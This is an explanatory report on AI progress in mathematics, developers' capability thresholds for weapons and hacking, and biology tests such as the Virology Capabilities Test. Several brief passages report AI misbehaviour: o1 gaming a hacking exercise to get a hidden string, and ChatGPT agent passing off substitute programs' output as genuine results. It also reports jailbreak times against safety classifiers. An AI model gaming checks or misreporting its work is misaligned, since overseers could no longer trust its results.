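OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems with a language model. According to a thread from the Lean community (2025), OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and didn't use tools, the internet or Lean, although nobody outside the company knew how much computation it had used. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed the problems translated by hand and up to three days to solve them.

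FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder than the Olympiad. It is the top level of a collection of research-grade problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of problems across FrontierMath, but the corrections can explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model in 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

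Benchmark problems have known answers. During 2026, models began to make progress on problems without known answers, though unreliably at first. In February, a challenge called First Proof set ten research-level questions, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such questions is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were likely to be correct, but experts had rejected another that it had been confident in. By August, OpenAI was claiming in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each of a selection of results had solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

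In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the result shows the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided.

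On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the results it judged significant into 372 groups. An advisory panel of mathematicians said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, which is little by the standards of research.

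Many of the manuscripts remain unverified. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is less than half a percent, but that figure includes only errors found so far, and few people have had time to read the papers.

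Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably solved the problem, but with a different proof from the one in the paper.

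The Riemann Hypothesis proof raises the same issue on a larger scale. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran its 17 million lines of Lean through several proof checkers, all of which accepted every step. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported confirming that the code stated the right problem. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which mathematicians were still checking. If it holds up, the most famous AI proof so far will be of a result that a person proved at about the same time.

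These results are strong evidence that the method produces real skill, since a model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. They are weaker evidence of why the skill grew. o1's scores rose with computation while the model stayed the same, but the systems of 2025 and 2026 also differed in design and training data, and their developers have not published enough to separate the causes. This hardly matters for forecasting the next model, provided that developers can keep increasing computation and improving design and training data together.

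It is harder to judge from successes alone whether a ceiling is near. Scores near 100% give little indication of how much further a model could go, and a list of its failures would be the most informative evidence. OpenAI has said that its model failed on thousands of the problems it was given, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish them. So far it has released statistics on the number of problems attempted.

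Some mathematicians suspect that the models are better at combining existing ideas than at finding new ones. Scientific American describes a result by Astra whose key step joined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI built on techniques from the 1980s to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November. The other half of that prize problem, the mass gap, remains open. The physicist Edward Witten guessed that a solution was "pretty far off" because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

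A ceiling of this kind would limit AI's contribution to mathematics more than it would reduce the danger from hacking or weapons. Most intrusions use familiar kinds of flaw, and the weapons that worry governments most already exist, so a persistent system could still be dangerous even if it could only combine known methods.

### Where success is cheap to check

Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground for AI because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, which is harder with poetry. He hoped the methods would also work elsewhere. A reliable check that is easy to run supplies the reward during training and afterwards finds the successes among many failures, as the judging software did when OpenAI's model had 10,000 submissions.

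The second effect can be very large. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of success, and 10,000 make it practically certain. Someone who can check 10,000 attempts can therefore use a far weaker model than someone who can check ten, unless the problem is beyond the weaker model altogether.

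Hacking offers checks of this kind. An attacker with a copy of the software can find out in seconds whether an exploit works, without alerting anyone. A developer can set up thousands of vulnerable machines and automatically reward a model for each one it breaks into. Capture-the-flag tasks already take this form. Developers can apply the same training directly to hacking, or to the programming it depends on, so skill at theorems doesn't need to transfer. The results so far are consistent with this, as Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated corporate intrusion by spring 2026.

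However, the easy check covers only part of a real intrusion. An attacker can't practise on a copy of a system whose design is unknown, and a break-in that works may still set off an alarm without the attacker knowing. Mathematics has no equivalent problem, because a failed proof step has no consequences.

A check can also reward the wrong thing. o1 got its hidden string without solving the intended puzzle, much as a Lean file can prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. A developer who trains a model on thousands of hacking exercises will reward any way of getting the string, including exploiting the testing system, unless somebody notices.

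Laboratory work is at the other extreme. An experiment may take days or weeks and use up costly materials, and if it fails, it may be unclear whether the plan was wrong or the person clumsy. Nobody can run 10,000 experiments to find the one that works. A developer who wanted to train a model by trial and error at the bench would face the same obstacle, since the model would get no reward until each experiment finished. Robots like the one in Boiko and colleagues' chemistry experiment could reduce the labour, but not the time cells take to grow.

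A computer prediction can stand in for an experiment, as it did when the drug-discovery software of 2022 scored molecules for toxicity. Predictions are fast enough for trial and error, but they can be wrong. A system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find wrong predictions as well as right ones, and only an experiment can tell them apart.

o1's own scores seem to fit this picture. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI reported that accuracy rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1 in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. It would be easy to conclude that reasoning helps less in biology, where more depends on knowing facts. But only 19 of the 198 questions are about biology, so the gain there amounts to between one and two questions, and the comparison can't bear much weight.

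Later results have weakened other early doubts about transfer. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of visual puzzles, asked why o1 did only modestly on them when it did so well in mathematics and programming contests. By 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% on that first version of the puzzles. The improvement is evidence against the view that reasoning models would stay confined to contests. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as laboratory work, because a program can check the answer to a puzzle as easily as the answer to a sum.

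The 2025 Olympiad is better evidence that training can improve answers that no program can grade with certainty. OpenAI's model wrote several pages of ordinary prose for each problem, and people had to read them to decide whether they were correct. First Proof suggests that the improvement was incomplete, since OpenAI was confident in a proof that turned out to be wrong. Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, a task that can't be graded automatically.

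The argument from first versions is much stronger for hacking than for weapons. Developers can apply the methods that worked in mathematics to hacking almost unchanged. For weapons, the argument depends on how much general reasoning and written knowledge help people in the laboratory. Written biology tests are a poor guide to that. A program can mark their answers as quickly as it marks algebra, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of test questions, and scores could rise much more than the models' ability to help anyone make a weapon.

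## The capabilities that developers and governments named as dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided which AI abilities should worry them before o1's successors appeared. Between September 2023 and May 2024, each published a policy built on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company commits itself to stronger safeguards. METR first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that it had wanted a guide for recognising progress and planning a response well before models came close to being dangerous. Setting thresholds early also helps because a company that has already seen its test results may be tempted to set the thresholds just above them.

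### Why weapons and hacking made the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which abilities to track most closely. There must be a plausible route from the ability to harm, the harm must be severe, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. The outcome must also be one that people could not have achieved with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

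OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets much lower thresholds, covering single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

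Biological and chemical weapons and hacking met all five criteria, but persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until 2025, did not. OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. It reasoned that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and classified expertise, and that nobody can study the subject fully without access to secrets. An ability can be extremely dangerous and still be a poor candidate for a threshold if the company can't test for it.

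Anthropic has also narrowed its list. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which discusses the October 2024 edition, describes a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind still names all four.

### The thresholds in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic's safety reports label these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, according to the summary *CB Threat Models*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". OpenAI announced a rewrite of its 2025 framework in August 2026, but in November it still rated models on the High and Critical scale.

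The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

| Policy and level | Weapons | Hacking | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Put safeguards in place before release |
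| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or attacks hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold | Maintain its existing "ASL-3" protections or better |
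| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop and use a new weapon | No threshold | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Justify release in a written safety case |
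| EU code of practice | Enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Assess the risk and keep it within limits the company has set and justified |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both describe a novice making a known weapon, whereas Critical and CB-2 mainly concern new weapons and more capable people. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities. The model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

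Google DeepMind's critical levels are harder to test than OpenAI's. An evaluator can check whether a model exploits flaws in hardened systems, as OpenAI's Critical level requires. Google DeepMind's levels depend on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so the evaluator must also estimate how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm.

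Surprisingly, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, even though its models are good at it. The policy covers weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. A model that takes over AISI's simulated corporate network without help does not cross any of these thresholds by doing so, though the same skill could count as evidence that it is capable of sabotage.

### How the promises changed

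Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, which required it to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of ability. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2, and a model that could meaningfully help a novice with weapons would have required ASL-3. That standard combined tighter security against model theft with stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

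Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, but it no longer specifies a set of controls for each future level. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that all developers of models past CB-2 have security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach that standard alone.

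Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The reasoning is coherent, but any developer can apply it to its rivals, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. An unconditional promise was more useful to competitors because they could rely on it.

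Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, including when it has a significant lead, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. The promise would not cover a model that could help develop a new biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

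Anthropic has also changed its threshold for more advanced weapons work. The version added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The 2026 policy refers instead to new weapons, and Anthropic revised the wording again in May to follow the threat more closely. These changes may well be improvements, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model below the threshold today would also have been below it a year earlier.

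In its 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings, the latter of which it had given o1 for weapons. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, possibly before the rewrite was finished.

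### Attackers, chances and harm

The reasoning behind all these thresholds is a multiplication. If *N* people would attempt an attack and each success does harm *H*, an uplift of *p*₁ − *p*₀ in each person's chance adds expected harm of

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*.

In an invented example, if 1,000 novices try to make a weapon and an AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, that adds 0.9 expected successes. If ten experts also try and the AI raises each one's chance from 5% to 6%, that adds 0.1. The AI helps each expert about eleven times as much as each novice, measured in percentage points, but novices account for more of the added successes because there are a hundred times as many of them.

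The AI raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 1.0 for novices and from 0.5 to 0.6 for experts, so novices overtake experts as the greater danger. This is the argument for a threshold based on novices and known weapons, but it is easy to reverse. The table counts the harm from one novice's success as 1.

| Assumption | Extra harm from novices | Extra harm from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.1 |
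| Only 100 novices try | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| The AI raises the experts' chance to 16% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| An expert's weapon does ten times as much harm | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards stop 95% of novices from using the AI, but no experts | 0.045 | 0.1 |

The assumption about harm is the main argument for Critical and CB-2. A new pathogen that spreads easily might kill millions, so a very small rise in an expert's chance of making one could outweigh a large rise in the chance that somebody makes a known poison. The assumption about safeguards explains why Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection for new weapons. A well-funded team may be able to bypass filters that stop most novices, or steal the model.

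Tests of a model can help estimate only a person's chance of success, not how many people would try, and the two may affect each other. If an easier route triples each person's chance and attracts three times as many people, expected successes rise ninefold.

For hacking, the number of attempts matters more than the number of attackers, since one person can run many copies of an agent at once. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking reflects this by covering models that remove the bottlenecks limiting the number of attacks. The damage is more often financial than physical, so a definition of severe harm that counted only deaths would leave out much of what OpenAI worries about.

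### Harm beyond existing tools

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that many warnings about the misuse of open-weight models failed to consider marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines and closed models. A chatbot that explains how pathogens spread adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. They also asked researchers to account for existing defences and for how easily defenders could respond to a new threat. They found most of the evidence of the time incomplete by these standards. The MIT classroom exercise of 2023 illustrates the problem, since it had no comparison group.

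Suppose the 1,000 novices in the invented example could already use a free model that gives them each a 0.09% chance of success. The new model then adds 0.1 expected successes instead of 0.9. For a regulator deciding whether to block the new model, 0.1 is the right number, because the free model would still be available.

But a comparison with the latest available tools can miss a danger that builds up gradually. Ten successive models that each raised the novices' chance by about a quarter would take it from 0.01% to 0.1%. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew tenfold. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences needs to know the total risk.

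All three companies therefore compare abilities with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. But all three may consider rivals' current models when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. Google DeepMind reasons that if an equally capable public model has few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the company with the weakest safeguards can lead the others to lower theirs.

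Anthropic has to explain any such argument in its regular risk reports. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Marginal risk is especially hard to calculate for hacking, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend the highest security for models that cross its hacking threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 to help them repair flaws before attackers found them, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Biology offers fewer quick fixes, because nobody can vaccinate a whole population overnight.

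### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Each developer judges its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision. The leaders who decide are also responsible for their company's commercial success, and finding a model too dangerous to release can be very expensive.

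The wording gives developers considerable discretion, because reasonable people could disagree about when help becomes "meaningful" or a target "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the safeguards required at High "super vague" and objected that the security controls lacked accountability. Anthropic once specified its tests in advance, but in 2024 it switched to requiring a reasoned case that a model was still far from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new dangers. That is a fair point, but fixed tests also make it harder for a company to explain away a failure.

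Developers' assessments of their own models sometimes produce results that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which obliged the company to strengthen safeguards during development as well as before release. However, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of most of the evidence.

Outside checks expanded in late 2026. In September, OpenAI said it would let independent groups assess its models' chemical, biological and hacking abilities throughout development, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so they are unlikely to determine whether a model has crossed a weapons or hacking threshold.

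The evaluator Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees.

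Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out information an independent researcher would consider important. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their conclusions. Roughly once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

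OpenAI has since called for industry-wide thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It complained that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, much the same problem that Anthropic had cited in February. A shared measure would make it harder for a company to choose a test that favours its own model, but perplexity measures general ability and cannot show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

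The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer, powers that voluntary evaluators lack. Under the code of practice, however, the Commission starts from risk limits that each company has proposed for itself.

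## Tests of biological knowledge in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had shown in a laboratory that a language model could help a novice make one. Much of their evidence came from written tests, on which models had begun to outscore scientists with doctorates. Each company said it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous, but neither claimed that the scores proved it. In January, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already called large-scale risks from the next models "increasingly hard to rule out".

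### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), appeared in April 2025. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC built it to measure practical help with laboratory problems, Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Earlier tests had mostly covered textbook knowledge. On one of them, o1 scored about 87% and human experts 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. A sceptic could argue, though, that a lack of textbook knowledge was never the main obstacle.

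A typical VCT question describes how someone has been growing a virus, under what conditions and for how long, and asks what has most likely gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The team wanted questions that a web search would not answer. It reviewed and edited the submissions, tried them out on non-experts and kept 322, of which 221 include an image.

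Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their self-declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, so a model able to beat the experts' average existed almost a year before the test came out. The models answered the whole test and each virologist only part of it, but o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions within their own specialties.

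The test's format partly explains why experts averaged only 22% in their own field. In the version they took, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets all five right 22% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time scores 44%. An 11-point difference in accuracy on individual statements can therefore double the score. On another set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, which OpenAI used in multiple-choice form, people averaged 40%, and even GPT-4o scored higher.

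Scores have continued to rise since, but the latest ones are hard to compare. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, and LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at 61%. Both are third-party trackers, and their figures may come from different versions of the test. In 2026, SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had beaten every other model SecureBio had tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a shorter version of the test, with 279 questions, and places a new model, Beam, among the best performers on the 107 questions that need no image. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107.

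Refusals also complicate the rankings. On two related SecureBio tests, one on human pathogens and one on general molecular biology, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. They beat the unreleased model on the questions they answered, but those may well have been the easier ones.

### Precautions without proof

The test's creators sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. xAI published a risk framework that mentioned possible safeguards for virology questions, and Anthropic began reporting VCT scores. OpenAI told Chow that it had added protections to o3, and that these protections blocked 98.7% of unsafe biological conversations during a thousand hours of adversarial testing. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have an almost even chance of getting through at least once, although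 OpenAI could ban the account long before then.

In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which no earlier model had carried. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the weapons threshold. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if further testing showed that it did not. Written tests could no longer settle the question because models were scoring too well on them.

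The protections target extended help with a weapons project and mostly don't cover single facts that anyone can look up. Separate AI models called classifiers check users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round these defences, and can train new classifiers on imitations of the jailbreaks they find. To make the model harder to steal, the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. The model file is so large that, with this limit, a thief might be caught before copying all of it.

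OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and do research over many steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how OpenAI defines High capability, but the company treated the agent as High anyway. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections. In August, OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model High, again saying that it had no definitive evidence the model met that definition.

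On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions meant to capture tacit knowledge, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts but did not beat their consensus score. SecureBio gave it 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it failed those too. Its clearest advantage was in searching the scientific literature. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on finding particular publications, whereas o3 averaged 1.5.

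OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend several hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The specialists thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. The agent made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. If the specialists were right, it was less useful to a complete novice, the person the High threshold describes, than to someone with partial training.

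OpenAI justified its decision by looking at several models together. It argued that each recent improvement seemed minor on its own, but earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and a series of small improvements could push a model over it. This approach guards against overlooking a gradual build-up of risk, but it also means the rating reflected a judgment about a trend more than any single result.

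The precautions did make some models harder to misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way to make one of them answer a wide range of harmful biological questions, and over seven hours to do the same for the other. AISI still found such a method for every system it tested.

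### Protocols and troubleshooting

AISI's report also contains the government's own biology results, from two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI first saw a model outperform experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, which closely matches the timing in the VCT results. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested outperformed the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher than they did. Experts averaged 44% on the biology questions, so the best model's score was about 83%. Other AI models graded the answers, and AISI says that checking such graders is still a significant part of its work.

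The institute also tested whether people without scientific training could write a protocol, the step-by-step plan for an experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a sensitive virology procedure as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI had found no clear effect on written plans, but they tested weaker models on different tasks.

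The 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities, so how much more likely the AI users were to succeed depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 34%, more than three times as high. If 30% had succeeded, it would be 67%, a little over twice as high.

In its tests, AISI counted a protocol as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10 on a marking scheme, which meant that it wasn't missing any essential part. AISI also had laboratories try a selection of AI-written protocols, and some of them worked. That is better evidence than a written score alone, but a competent scientist may notice and correct problems that would defeat a novice.

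Models did worse when they had to complete a longer design task themselves. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering. Given only general instructions, the agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still estimated that AI assistance might cut such work from weeks to days.

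### What a high score implies

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argue that the models of 2024 already raised the risk of biological weapons. They think safety assessments have relied too heavily on the assumption that novices will fail without tacit, hands-on knowledge, which would make a model that can only write fairly harmless. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They identify the elements of success in technical projects like his and argue that language models can put these into words. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they judged the guidance on a demanding virology procedure accurate.

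The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult laboratory work. But he did it years before language models could help, so it is also evidence that such people may not need AI. It is weak evidence of how often they succeed, because failures rarely become case studies. The dialogues are more direct evidence about the models, but they cannot show whether a novice could follow the guidance or would have done worse with a search engine.

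In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' published tests. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one model in ten could help a novice make a weapon, that all such models pass a test, and that 80% of the harmless ones pass too. A model that fails is then harmless, but one that passes has only a 12% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test.

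Many tests also differ from the work they are supposed to represent. In one common set, models must find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could read the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative because it covers practical problems of growing viruses. But it cannot test manual skill or whether someone could assemble a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg doubted that manual skill matters as much as some sceptics claim, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

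Outsiders often could not tell what the developers' private tests measured. For a trial of weapons planning, Anthropic had set five times the score of a group using the internet as its sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which is possible only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range. At the time, Ho and Berg could find no published biological test results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

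Despite all this, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests had made it plausible, though they had not shown, that amateurs could make weapons with AI help. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical, concluding in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the available studies did not point to an immediate risk. The two positions are closer than they look, since a regulator who wants positive evidence before restricting a model can reasonably side with Peppin and colleagues, while a developer that has promised to act under uncertainty cannot wait for that evidence.

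SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* concedes that studies of people working with AI would be the strongest evidence, but defends written tests as stronger evidence than purely theoretical arguments. These tests are also quick enough to run on every new model. A laboratory trial can take months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

Biological design models, many of them trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, might do more to increase the worst harm a capable team could cause than to increase the number of capable people. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reported in August that a Stanford-led team had used one to design viruses that infect and kill *E. coli*. These viruses are not weapons and might help treat bacterial infections, but Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins warned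 that the governance needed to steer such work safely does not exist. For now, using these models takes expertise, which agents may eventually supply. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use one in 2025, the agent could not install it, wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as genuine results. A year later, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could begin to operate such tools. How well agents can design anything with them still needs testing.

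### Estimates of epidemic risk

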